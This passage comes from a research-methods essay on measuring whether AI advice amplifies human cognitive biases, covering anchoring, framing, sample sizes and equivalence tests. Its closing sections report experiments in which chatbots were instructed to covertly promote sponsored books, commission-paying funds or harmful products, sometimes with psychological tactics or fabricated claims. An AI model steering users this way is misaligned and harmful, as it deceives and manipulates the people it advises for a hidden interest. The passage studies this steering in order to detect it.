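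With the countdown, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure strengthens anchoring. However, the countdown also made the experts less accurate when they worked alone, and it had no effect on the AI. The experts' error rose from 13.6 to 15.3, so if the right weight for the AI was 0.50 without the countdown, the formula gives about 0.56 with it. That is an increase of 0.06, almost the same as the 0.07 increase in the coefficient.

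The AI did mislead some of the experts. One common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of 560 judgments (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of that threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's prediction was. In another 29, the AI's advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct side. The 38 errors matter, but they don't prove bias, because anyone who gives the AI's advice the ideal weight will still sometimes make an error by following it.

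The design has a bigger problem, which is that no group repeated the task without AI. Experts would have given somewhat different answers after two weeks anyway, and those new answers would tend to resemble the AI's because both depend on the image. Suppose that the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the first estimate, the second estimate and the AI's prediction all have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15. An expert who ignored the AI completely would still produce an AI coefficient of

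25² / (2 × 25² + 15²) = 0.42.

That is nearly the reported 0.44. If half of the variance in the expert's errors carried over from the first round to the second, the coefficient would be 0.21. These figures are illustrative, but they show that some of the 0.44 may not be an effect of the advice.

The same problem affects a more encouraging result. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference could arise even if the experts couldn't tell good advice from bad. An expert whose first estimate was badly wrong would probably have done better on a second look without AI, which would have moved her estimate towards an accurate prediction even if she had never seen it.

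More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a score from 0 to 1, which fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience. The score doesn't distinguish moving towards the AI's estimate from moving away from it. For example, an expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and then says 20% scores 0.33. Experienced people may score lower just because their estimates vary less from one day to the next. They may also be right to rely less on the AI if they are more accurate than their colleagues.

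### More time as a remedy

If people anchor on someone else's answer because they stop adjusting it too soon, more time should weaken the effect. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested this on 47 people who predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from a simple statistical model. On eight questions, the experimenters reversed a correct prediction, so the AI gave a wrong answer that participants had a good chance of spotting. Participants disagreed with these wrong answers 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

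A second experiment divided 479 people into five groups. In two of them, people had 25 seconds for a question when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. One of these two groups also saw whether the confidence was low or high. Setting the time this way did not improve overall accuracy, which was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the group without AI. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the group that could see its confidence was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI and 61.8% in the group without AI.

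The AI's wrong answers clearly did harm, but people may have had a good reason to follow them. The experimenters had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, when its true accuracy in the second experiment was 60%. Someone who is right 62% of the time and believes the 85% figure should follow the AI whenever the two disagree, because she would calculate that the AI has a 78% chance of being right in those cases (if their errors are independent). Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as giving the AI's answer more weight than the evidence justifies, but they measure it by how often people agree with the AI. People could also agree often because they believed the false accuracy figure. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to give people the true figure.

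### Suggested labels that become the answer key

Annotators label data, for example by marking whether a social media post supports a policy, and developers use the labels to train or test AI systems. To save time, developers often have a model suggest each label for an annotator to accept or correct. The annotator is then making a choice with AI advice, and researchers can end up using that choice as part of the ground truth for judging other advice.

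In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants read that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them to control the errors. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure when they rejected one, and the other half only had to mark it as wrong.

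Those who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other half, and the difference disappeared in a regression that accounted for other factors. Whether a figure matches a table does not depend on having to type a correction, so the lower rejection rate looks like a violation of procedure invariance. People may have been avoiding effort, or some may have looked for the right figure, found that it was the one the AI had suggested, and changed their minds, which would be a good reason to accept it.

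Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. However, four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, which gave sceptical participants an advantage. If only one in twenty had been wrong, they might have done worse than everyone else.

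The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, but this had no detectable effect on how participants treated the other seven. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect either. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Many of the errors they missed may have been too hard for them even without a suggestion, but no group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

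An earlier study, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), did have such a group. In it, 21 students labelled tweets about pandemic measures as supportive, critical, neutral or unrelated. Seven worked alone, seven saw suggestions from a fixed model, and seven saw suggestions from a model that learned from their answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.78 with the fixed model's suggestions. Accuracy, judged against experts' labels, was 71% without suggestions and 91% with the fixed model's.

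This may partly have been a success, but the students with suggestions agreed with each other much more than the four experts had, whose score was 0.54. Some of the tweets were ambiguous, and a shared suggestion can hide that by leading everyone to the same answer. The suggestions were also unusually good on the tweets that the researchers used for scoring, where 97% matched the experts' labels, probably because those tweets came from the set used to train the model. On tweets that the model had not seen, it was right 68% of the time. The students accepted about 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, which Beck, Lee and colleagues take as evidence that the students stayed critical. The stable rate shows that their trust was not growing, but a constant pull towards the suggestions would also produce a stable rate.

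High agreement between annotators normally suggests that their labels are reliable, because people who work independently are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. This does not hold if they have all seen the same suggestions, because annotators who accept every suggestion will agree perfectly even if every label is wrong.

Labels made with AI suggestions can inflate the scores of models tested against them. Suppose a model is right on 70% of items, and annotators keep all of its correct labels but also accept 40% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy against their labels is 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 82%. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found such an effect in subjective tasks with several plausible answers. Suggestions from a language model changed the distribution of people's labels, and language models scored significantly higher against those labels. The suggestions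 made annotators more confident but no faster.

A safer procedure is to have people and models label each item separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses one where a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, all independently, and there are only two possible labels, the final label is right in

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 83%

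of cases, and only 38% of items need the second person. She should not know which of the two labels came from the AI.

### Tests that need no answer key

The surest way to separate anchoring from a sensible response to evidence is to give people a number that isn't evidence and tell them so. BIT did this with its random number of births. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) adds a comparison. It presents the same numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source, calculates an anchoring index for each, and subtracts one from the other. The experiment tested language models, but the design would also work on people.

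Suppose a tester asks savers how much they will need each month in retirement, a question with no answer to look up, and gets these medians:

| | After £1,200 | After £2,400 | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savers know that the number is random | £1,700 | £1,940 | 0.20 |
| Savers believe that the number is a chatbot's advice | £1,500 | £2,160 | 0.55 |

The index of 0.20 in the first row is evidence of bias, because a random number is no reason to change an estimate. The difference of 0.35 shows how much more people respond to a number that they take for advice. It does not show whether they are right to do so, which depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Nor does it follow that 0.20 of the 0.55 is bias. Someone who has moved halfway because she trusts the chatbot may have no further pull left to feel, or the two influences may add up. (The tester has to invent the advice for this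 experiment, and should tell participants so at the end.)

Some people may not believe that the number is random. A good solution is to let them produce it themselves. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* describes an experiment in which legal professionals threw two dice before deciding on a sentence. Their sentences still shifted towards the number they had thrown.

A second test gives everyone the same advice but varies when it appears. Suppose savers' unaided estimates average £1,600, and the chatbot's estimate is £2,400. Savers who write down their own estimate before seeing the chatbot's move to an average of £1,840, which puts a weight of 0.3 on the advice. Those who see the chatbot's figure first give an average of £2,080, which is 0.6 of the way from £1,600 to £2,400. Both groups end up with the same information, so a difference in information can't explain the £240 gap. But the gap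 doesn't show which group is biased. If the chatbot is as accurate as the savers, the first group has stuck too closely to its own answers and the second has moved too far.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports that people anchored more strongly on a number when it came before the facts of a problem than when it came after them. The preprint warrants caution because its stated effect size (0.52) is well below the value of about 0.8 implied by its averages and standard deviations. Its anchoring measure also requires the true answer, so a tester without that answer would need the version above.

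A third test uses quantities that must add up to 100%. One group estimates the chance that a pension fund will beat inflation, and another estimates the chance that it won't. Without seeing a number first, the groups give average estimates of 45% and 55%. If both groups first see a randomly chosen 20%, their averages might fall to 40% and 48%, a total of 88%. Whatever the true chance is, the errors in those two averages must add up to at least 12 points.

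With real advice, this test can miss anchoring completely. Suppose the chatbot gives the first group a 70% chance that the fund beats inflation, and the second group the equivalent 30% chance that it doesn't. If both groups move halfway to the chatbot's figure from their own estimates of 45% and 55%, they end up at 57.5% and 42.5%, which still add up to 100%. The total stays at 100% whenever both groups give the chatbot's figure the same weight, even if that figure is worthless. The test detects anchoring only when the pull differs between the two questions, for instance because people give high percentages more weight than low ones.

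Changing the units has a similar limit. A chatbot could tell half of the savers that they will need £1,500 a month and the other half £18,000 a year, then ask everyone for a monthly figure. If the medians are £1,600 and £1,750, the unit has affected the estimates, and no fact about retirement explains the difference. The larger number may have pulled people's answers up, or some people may have divided badly. The tester can prevent division errors by providing a calculator. Equal medians would show only that the unit made no difference, because savers in both groups could still be giving the advice far too much weight.

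An irrelevant number can also influence people through the AI's answers. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* put the result of an imaginary dice throw at the start of a shoplifting case, and the sentences implied by the AI's answers changed with it. According to *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the language model gpt-oss-120B ignored anchors on general-knowledge questions, with a median index of 0. On invented quantities, its median index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so it more or less repeated the number it had seen. That may be reasonable when the question contains no other clue, but it is worrying for questions that nobody can check. Suppose a saver mentions an irrelevant figure, the chatbot's estimate has an index of 0.6, and she gives its advice a weight of 0.5. Any change in the figure then moves her estimate by 0.3 times as much through the chatbot alone. She might mistake the chatbot's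 estimate for independent support, although it partly reflects the figure she mentioned.

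## How large an effect must be and how many people it takes to see it

Only inconsistency beyond random variation counts as a violation, so a tester needs to know how often people change their answers when asked the same question again in the same words.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave 2,058 American adults 16 classic experiments on biases and a survey about prices. They repeated everything two to four weeks later, giving each person the same versions of the experiments. The two sets of answers agreed 82% on average, but that figure is only a rough guide because it counts near misses on numerical questions as partial agreement.

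### Telling a slip from a change of preference

Psychologists use true-and-error models to separate errors from real changes in preference. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) assumes that a person has one true preference about a problem throughout a block of questions. If she answers the same problem differently within the block, one of her answers is an error. Her true preference may change between blocks.

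Suppose a person answers against their true preference with probability e. Their two answers to the same question differ when exactly one of them is an error, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If 18% of people give different answers when asked twice, e is 10%.

Suppose 1,000 savers answer each of two wordings twice in one session, with other questions in between, and e is 10% for both wordings. The table compares a case in which nobody's preference depends on the wording with one in which 100 savers really prefer bonds under the loss wording and shares under the other.

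| Answers from 1,000 savers | Nobody's preference depends on the wording | 100 savers' preferences do |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers to the same wording | 180 | 180 |
| Different first answers to the two wordings | 180 | 244 |
| Bonds twice under the loss wording, shares twice under the other | 8 | 73 |
| Shares twice under the loss wording, bonds twice under the other | 8 | 7 |

With one answer per wording, 244 savers switch in the second case, most of them only because they slipped. The third row separates the two cases much better, because a saver with a fixed preference has to slip twice in the right places to produce that pattern. Only about 8 in 1,000 do, compared with about two in three savers whose preference really depends on the wording. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) had 220 people judge each problem four times to test whether violations such as choosing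 a dominated option were real rather than slips.

Slips can also create a presentation effect if one version is more confusing than the other. Suppose 80% of savers prefer shares under either wording, but they slip 5% of the time on the clear version and 25% of the time on the confusing one. Then 77% choose shares on the clear version and 65% on the confusing one. This 12-point gap is bad for savers, but clearer writing would remove it.

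*Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* considers a similar explanation for people who choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In the casino results, players priced the dollar bet higher in 415 of 484 cases but chose the two bets almost equally often. Perhaps most of them preferred the dollar bet, priced it accordingly, and chose almost at random because the bets seemed close. If so, about 196 choices of the P bet would have gone with a higher price for the dollar bet. The actual number was 185, which is close enough that the explanation needs checking. Asking people to make each choice twice would help test it, since people who choose at random contradict themselves half the time.

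When slips occur at the same rate e under both wordings, they multiply the presentation effect by 1 − 2e, which shrinks it. A chatbot can therefore appear to amplify framing just by making people more careful. If the wording really changes the preference of 12% of savers, and advice cuts their slips from 20% to 5%, the presentation effect rises from 7.2 to 10.8 points. A tester can catch this by showing some people in each group the same version twice.

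### From an effect to a number of people

The standard error of a result measures how far it typically strays from the true value by chance. If n people each choose between two options, and about half choose each, the standard error of the share is √(0.25/n). Subtracting one independent share from another adds their variances. With n people in each cell, the standard errors are therefore

- √(0.5/n) for a presentation effect, which compares two cells
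- √(1/n) for D, the difference in violation, which compares four.

By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Testers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result when the effect is real. Since 80% of estimates fall no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives 3.92 divided by the square of the presentation effect, or 7.84 divided by the square of D.

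| What the tester wants to detect | People per cell | People in all |
|---|---|---|
| A presentation effect of 10 points | 392 | 784 |
| A D of 10 points | 784 | 3,136 |
| A D of 5 points | 3,136 | 12,544 |

So it takes 16 times as many people to detect that advice halves a 10-point effect as to detect the effect itself. Gelman (2023) derives this ratio in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* by assuming that D is half the size of the original effect. Because the estimate of D also has twice the standard error, the tester needs 4² = 16 times the sample.

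The ratio depends on the second assumption. If advice removes the effect completely, four times as many people are enough. If it reverses a 10-point effect to 10 points in the other direction, D is 20 points and 784 people are enough. A post on Data Colada works out a case in between, where detecting a 70% reduction takes a four-group study of 800 people, compared with 100 for the original two-group study.

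A smaller study will probably miss a real effect, and if its result is significant, it will tend to exaggerate the effect. With 784 people spread over four cells, a real D of 5 points has only a 10% chance of reaching significance. By Gelman's calculation, the significant results would overstate that effect more than threefold on average, at about 17 points.

The same arithmetic applies to a finished trial. In the BIT trial, the standard error of the change in the hotel effect was about 4 points, so the smallest change the trial could reliably detect was about 2.8 × 4 = 11 points. A real change of 5 points would have had roughly a one in four chance of being significant. The trial's insignificant results for the reflective chatbot are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot had no effect.

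### What large replications found

To plan a test, the tester has to guess how large the effect is in people who get no advice, and the original experiments are often a bad guide. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated experiments on 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They measured most effects in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. When about half of people choose an option, a d of 0.2 is a difference of about 10 percentage points.

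The disease problem's effect replicated, but its d fell from 1.13 in 1981 to 0.60, or from 50 percentage points to about 29. The effect was much the same in the United States as elsewhere and in laboratories as online, and it varied between samples no more than chance would produce. Someone who planned from the 1981 result would recruit about 500 people to test whether advice halves the effect. If the true effect is the replicated one, that study would have a 37% chance of detecting the halving, and it would need about 1,500 people instead.

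For sunk costs, Klein and colleagues asked people whether they would go to an important football game in freezing weather. People were keener to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free, with a d of 0.27, slightly larger than the original 0.23. The effect was significant in only half of the samples. Most samples had between 80 and 200 people, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably, though the combined data leave little doubt that it exists.

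Anchoring was far stronger, with d ranging from 1.17 to 2.42 on four questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. The original figure was 0.93, but it came from a different design and calculation, so the effect has not necessarily grown. Anchoring also varied a lot between samples, perhaps because some people knew more about Everest or Chicago than others.

In a second project, *Many Labs 2*, Klein and a larger team repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people, and 15 of the findings were statistically significant in the original direction. One of these was a framing effect from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper. People imagine buying a cheap item and an expensive one, and can save a few dollars on one of them by travelling 20 minutes to another shop. The total price and the saving are the same whichever item is discounted. Originally, 68% would make the trip when the discount was on the cheap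 item and 29% when it was on the expensive one. In the replication, the figures were 49% and 32%, so the effect shrank from 39 percentage points to 17.

Two other effects reversed direction in replication, which matters for choosing a test. One experiment asked some people which of two parents should get custody of a child and others which should be refused it. In the original, 64% awarded custody to the parent with more extreme good and bad points and 55% refused it to that same parent, which violates procedure invariance. The replication found 45.5% and 47.6%, a much smaller effect in the opposite direction. The other experiment asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. Answering the relationship question first made the two answers much more closely correlated in the original but slightly less so in the replication.

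Question order affects some answers. Americans in an old survey were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if they had first answered a question about American reporters in communist countries. In the 2014 project, which mostly asked about North Korea, this effect was larger (d = 0.30) than in the original (d = 0.16). Neither result gives a good estimate of the effect of reordering options in a chatbot's reply, because the order of options differs from the order of questions.

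Experiments by Toubia and colleagues on framing, anchoring, sunk costs and outcome bias all reproduced the known effects, both the first time and weeks later, which adds some reassurance.

### The dispute over nudges

Many of these experiments use imaginary choices. Research on nudges covers more ordinary behaviour, such as what people eat or how they save. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options. The best-known example is a default. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 published effects and found an average d of 0.43.

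That average is probably too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for this and got an average of 0.04, or 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. The corrected average was zero for nudges that provide information. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, it was between 0.12 and 0.23, but the evidence was inconclusive about whether it was above zero.

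Later work found similar results. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) adjusted for publication bias and reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes an analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies, in which the corrected average was also indistinguishable from zero.

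Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero does not mean nudges have no effect. The correction methods assume true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. About 91% of the published effects are positive, so the methods infer many unpublished negative ones to balance them. The same models imply that effects in the expected direction average between 0.26 and 0.44.

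This point about the average is fair, but it doesn't help much with planning. If true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the positive ones must average about 0.24, whatever the nudges are. To plan with that figure, a tester would have to know in advance which nudges have positive effects. A post on Data Colada argues that an average of 447 such different effects has no useful meaning.

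Another Data Colada post gives the average effect in academic papers as 8.7 percentage points. The average falls to 6.4 without one doubtful study, in which telling shoppers that organic bananas cost the same as ordinary ones supposedly raised the organic share from 25% to 76%. Detecting that advice halves a 6.4-point effect would take about 30,600 people. A tester would do better to start from a large replication of one particular effect, using the same problem if possible.

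### Which tests are practical

The next table applies the formula for D to these effects. For effects measured in standard deviations, the number of people needed per cell is 31.4 divided by the square of D. The figures for status quo and units are less reliable because they come from the smaller experiments that Pilli and Nallur describe.

| Test | Effect without advice | Change to detect | People in all | Verdict |
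|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on an extreme number | 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations | Half the effect | 90 to 370 | Easy, if the chatbot cannot simply look up the answer |
| Disease problem | 29 points | 14.5 points | 1,500 | Practical |
| Status quo, college problem | 23 points | 11.5 points | 2,400 | Practical, if a larger sample confirms the effect |
| Decoy among realistic products | Near zero | A new effect of 10 points | 3,100 | Practical, but can only detect harm |
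| Discount on a cheap or an expensive item | 17 points | 8.5 points | 4,300 | Expensive |
| Question order, foreign reporters | 15 points | 7.5 points | 5,600 | Expensive, and unlike most advice |
| Units, miles or minutes | 13.5 points | 6.75 points | 6,900 | Expensive, though the versions match well |
| Sunk cost, football ticket | 0.27 standard deviations | 0.135 standard deviations | 6,900 | Expensive |

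(BIT's hotel question produced a much larger sunk cost effect than the football ticket, but its two versions also differed in what people still had to pay.)

Attribute framing is missing from the table because these replications did not include it. Testers who start with it, as recommended earlier, should first measure its effect in several hundred people who receive no advice.

Halving a presentation effect is a reasonable target for an experiment, but smaller changes can matter once many people use a chatbot. If a million people take its advice and that advice adds 5 percentage points to the effect, at least 50,000 more of them make choices that depend on the wording. So the changes that matter most to a regulator may be among the hardest to detect.

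### Effects with no room to move

The decoy row shows a floor effect. If a bias is absent without AI advice, the advice can create it but not reduce it, so the experiment can detect harm but not benefit. A small bias causes nearly the same problem. If the effect without advice is 6 points, advice can reduce it by at most 6 points unless it reverses the bias, and detecting even the full 6-point reduction takes about 8,700 people.

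A ceiling effect occurs when nearly everyone chooses the same option, which limits how large the presentation effect can be. If an average of 95% of people choose surgery across two wordings, the effect can be at most 10 points, which happens when 100% choose it under one wording and 90% under the other.

A small pilot study can help avoid both problems, but only partly. With 50 people per version, each share has a standard error of about 7 points, which is small enough to distinguish 50% from 95%. The presentation effect has a standard error of 10 points, so the pilot can't be used to distinguish an effect of 5 points from one of 20. The tester should use the pilot to drop problems with lopsided answers, and take the size of the effect from larger studies.

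### Asking the same people twice

Showing everyone both versions greatly reduces the number of people needed, because only those who switch add to the uncertainty. If s is the share of people who answer the two wordings differently and δ is the presentation effect, the number needed to detect the effect is

n = 7.84 (s − δ²) / δ².

In the earlier example, the preferences of 100 savers in 1,000 really depended on the wording. Slips reduced the visible effect to 8 points, and 24.4% of savers gave different first answers to the two wordings. By the formula, the test needs about 290 people, compared with about 1,225 if separate groups had seen the two wordings. The reduction in sample size is just as large for D.

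As with any repeated question, people may stick to their first answer, and this may happen more often in the group with AI. A chatbot might explain in the first session that 5 losing years in 20 leaves 15 without a loss, and its users would then be quicker to spot the matching question a week later. Some of the apparent benefit of the advice would then come from recognizing the question. Randomizing the order of the versions helps check for this, because the first answers alone give an ordinary comparison between groups. If the effect of wording is much larger in the first answers than across the pairs, people probably noticed that the questions matched.

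Repeated sessions also increase dropout. In the study by Toubia and colleagues, 82% of the 2,509 people who completed the first session completed all four, and each of those who did earned $37.

Another way to reduce the number of participants is to give each person several different problems, with a coin toss choosing the version of each. If a person's answers to different problems are unrelated, using ten problems reduces the number needed to detect an average D of 5 points from about 12,500 to about 1,250. Nobody sees both versions of a problem, so nobody can notice that two versions match. But the result is an average over all ten problems, so advice that amplifies framing effects in half of them and weakens them in the other half could appear to have no effect. Detecting a D within one problem or one subgroup still takes the full number of participants.

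### Showing that advice makes no difference

A company that wants to claim its chatbot does not affect how people respond to wording needs an equivalence test. An insignificant D is not enough, since a small enough study will almost always produce one. The company first chooses a margin m, the largest change that would be too small to matter. It then tests two hypotheses, that D is at least m and that D is at most −m, each at the 5% level. It can reject both if the whole 90% confidence interval for D lies between −m and m, in which case D is probably within the margin.

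If advice truly makes no difference, 80% power requires 8.57/m² people per cell, where m is the margin expressed as a proportion. A margin of 10 percentage points requires about 3,400 people in total, and a margin of 5 points requires about 13,700.

The BIT trial was too small for such a claim. The reflective chatbot reduced the hotel effect from 29 points to 24. With a standard error of about 4 points, the 90% interval for that change runs from a reduction of nearly 12 points to an increase of nearly 2, so even a 10-point margin would be too narrow.

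The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that the interval fits. A sensible margin depends on the size of the original effect. A 10-point margin might be tolerable for a 29-point effect, but for an 8-point effect it would allow advice that more than doubled people's sensitivity to the wording.

If a regulator only cares whether advice makes things worse, the company has to reject only one of the two hypotheses, that D is at least m in the harmful direction. With a margin of 5 points, this test requires about 9,900 people.

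## Exploitation that leaves choices the same under every presentation

An invariance test can miss an adviser that pushes everybody towards the same option, and a larger sample doesn't help. Suppose savers choose between funds A and B after reading about them in one of two equivalent wordings. These percentages choose A:

| | First wording | Second wording | Presentation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
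| No advice | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Chatbot | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The company behind the chatbot earns a commission on fund B, and 90% of the chatbot's users buy B whichever wording they read. D is −20 points, so the chatbot seems to have made savers less sensitive to wording. But it has also raised the average share buying B from 50% to 90%. The minimum error that a tester can prove has fallen from 10% to zero, yet if half of the savers prefer A, at least 40% of all savers now buy the wrong fund.

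A cognitive bias can still cause this. Suppose the chatbot answers every question by dwelling on the years in which A lost money. The tester varies the wording of the question, but every saver reads the same loss wording about A, which pushes them all toward B. The test detects a bias only if the bias influences savers more under one of the tested presentations than under the other. The tester could rewrite half of the replies to describe years without a loss, but only if she already suspected the loss wording. If the chatbot relies on flattery instead, the rewritten replies will steer savers to B just as effectively.

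Suppose a charity runs a different chatbot and earns nothing from either fund. Its chatbot tells every saver that the two funds hold the same investments, but A charges 1.5% a year and B charges 0.2%. Once they know this, 90% of savers choose B under both wordings. The table for this chatbot is identical to the one above, so no calculation based on those four percentages can distinguish the two chatbots. The difference would appear only if something else changed, because the charity's chatbot would recommend A if A became the cheaper fund, while the company's would recommend A if the commission moved to it.

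### Steering measured by other means

Some researchers have measured steering directly by choosing at random which option the adviser promotes. Greubel and colleagues did this with their two providers of an imaginary index fund. Provider A took 2 units of currency from each payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. Since the market multiplies both investments by the same amount, an investor who pays in x units each period only needs to compare

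(x − 2) × 0.91 with (x − 6) × 0.97.

For 45 units, this gives 39.1 for A and 37.8 for B. For 100 units, it gives 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B. A is better below about 67 units, and B is better above that. Investors chose x before they saw the exact fees, so the advice could not change which provider was better for them.

Of 300 investors without advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. Among 600 who talked to a chatbot that didn't claim to represent anyone, the share was 87.2% when the chatbot promoted that provider and 34.4% when it promoted the other.

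The steering also shows up if one ignores which provider was better. A random draw decided which provider to promote, so about half of the investors would have picked that provider if the chatbot had no influence, but about 76% did. The experiment also randomly swapped the providers' invented names, a change of presentation that made no detectable difference to how often investors chose well. A tester who checked only the effect of the names would therefore have missed the steering.

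In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495, a choice with no right answer. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got five books, one of which the software had marked at random as sponsored. If sponsorship had no influence, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot that listed the sponsored book first but described it neutrally, 26.8% did. With a chatbot instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

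Each version had about 400 participants. The results did not differ significantly between the five language models that Salvi and colleagues tested. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported noticing any bias.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in every version, with no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had convinced people, because those it had only pressured would have taken the money. But the offer only tests whether participants value the book at more than a dollar. Someone who valued the sponsored book at $3 would keep it, even if she would have been happier with another book that she valued at $6.

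In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave AI advisers hidden incentives to do harm. They recruited 233 people and assigned each to either financial or emotional decisions. The financial decisions were about buying a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and clothes from an online shop. Each scenario described a user's needs and budget and offered four options, one of which the researchers had designed to fit the user best. The other three were a product that might not exist, one that cost too much, and one with a subscription that would become expensive later.

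Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns to one of three advisers based on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The neutral adviser had instructions to help the user. The manipulative adviser had a hidden incentive to promote a particular harmful option, and the third adviser had the same incentive plus a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial scenarios, people made a harmful switch in 61.4% of decisions with the manipulative adviser and 59.6% with the version that had the list of tactics, compared with 28.3% with the neutral adviser. In the emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with a friend, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%.

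The paper's abstract gives 62.3% instead of 61.4% and, more importantly, 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral adviser. Each group in the financial scenarios had only about 40 people, who made three decisions each, and the main comparison treats those decisions as independent. But even with the less favourable figures, and counting each person's three decisions as one, the smallest gap is 24 points, or about 2.2 standard errors, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

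A "harmful switch" also includes moving from one harmful option to another, so it doesn't always mean that the adviser talked someone out of a good choice. The study also had no group without advice. The neutral adviser moved people towards the best option in 31.7% of financial decisions, compared with about 5% for the two manipulative advisers, so part of the gap reflects the help that the manipulative advisers didn't give. Greubel and colleagues could separate the two effects because they included a group without advice.

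In all three experiments, the researchers told the AI what to promote. The results therefore show what a chatbot can do when instructed, but give little evidence of how often commercial chatbots do it. A model told only which product pays a commission might not promote it, although Greubel and colleagues cite tests in which commercial incentives did change what models recommended.

### How much of the shift comes from a bias

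Besides exploiting a cognitive bias, an adviser can steer people by making false claims or by relying on trust that would have been reasonable if the adviser were honest.

False claims seem to explain little of it. Salvi and colleagues found outright fabrication only 3 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. In Sabour and colleagues' study, the adviser with the list of tactics gave fabricated information in 3.9% of its replies about money.

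In the index fund experiment, the chatbot could mislead an investor who should choose A by truthfully saying that B charges a lower management fee. Investors seem to have leaned towards the lower management fee even without the chatbot's advice. Without advice, 72% of those who should have chosen A chose B, as did 88% of those who should have chosen B. Many probably compared the management fees of 3% and 9% and gave too little weight to the charge on each payment. This habit is a bias that a chatbot promoting B could exploit.

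If the chatbot's influence came mainly from this bias, its bad advice should have worked better when it promoted B than when it promoted A. The results don't show this. Among investors who should have chosen A, the chatbot's promotion of B cut the share choosing correctly from 28.1% to 15.8%, a fall of 44%. Among those who should have chosen B, its promotion of A cut the share from 87.7% to 48.4%, a fall of 45%. So it talked about the same proportion of people out of the right answer whether their habit helped it or got in its way. (The groups without advice had only about 120 and 180 people, so the close match is partly luck.)

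Trust is a more likely explanation. When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time. An investor who is right 64% of the time on her own would choose better by following an honest version of that chatbot, and nobody told her that this one had been instructed to promote a particular provider.

But reasonable trust doesn't explain everything. Investors followed the bank's chatbot just as often even though they knew about the bank's financial interest. People should give a recommendation less weight if they think such an interest may have determined it, so these investors may have trusted the chatbot too much.

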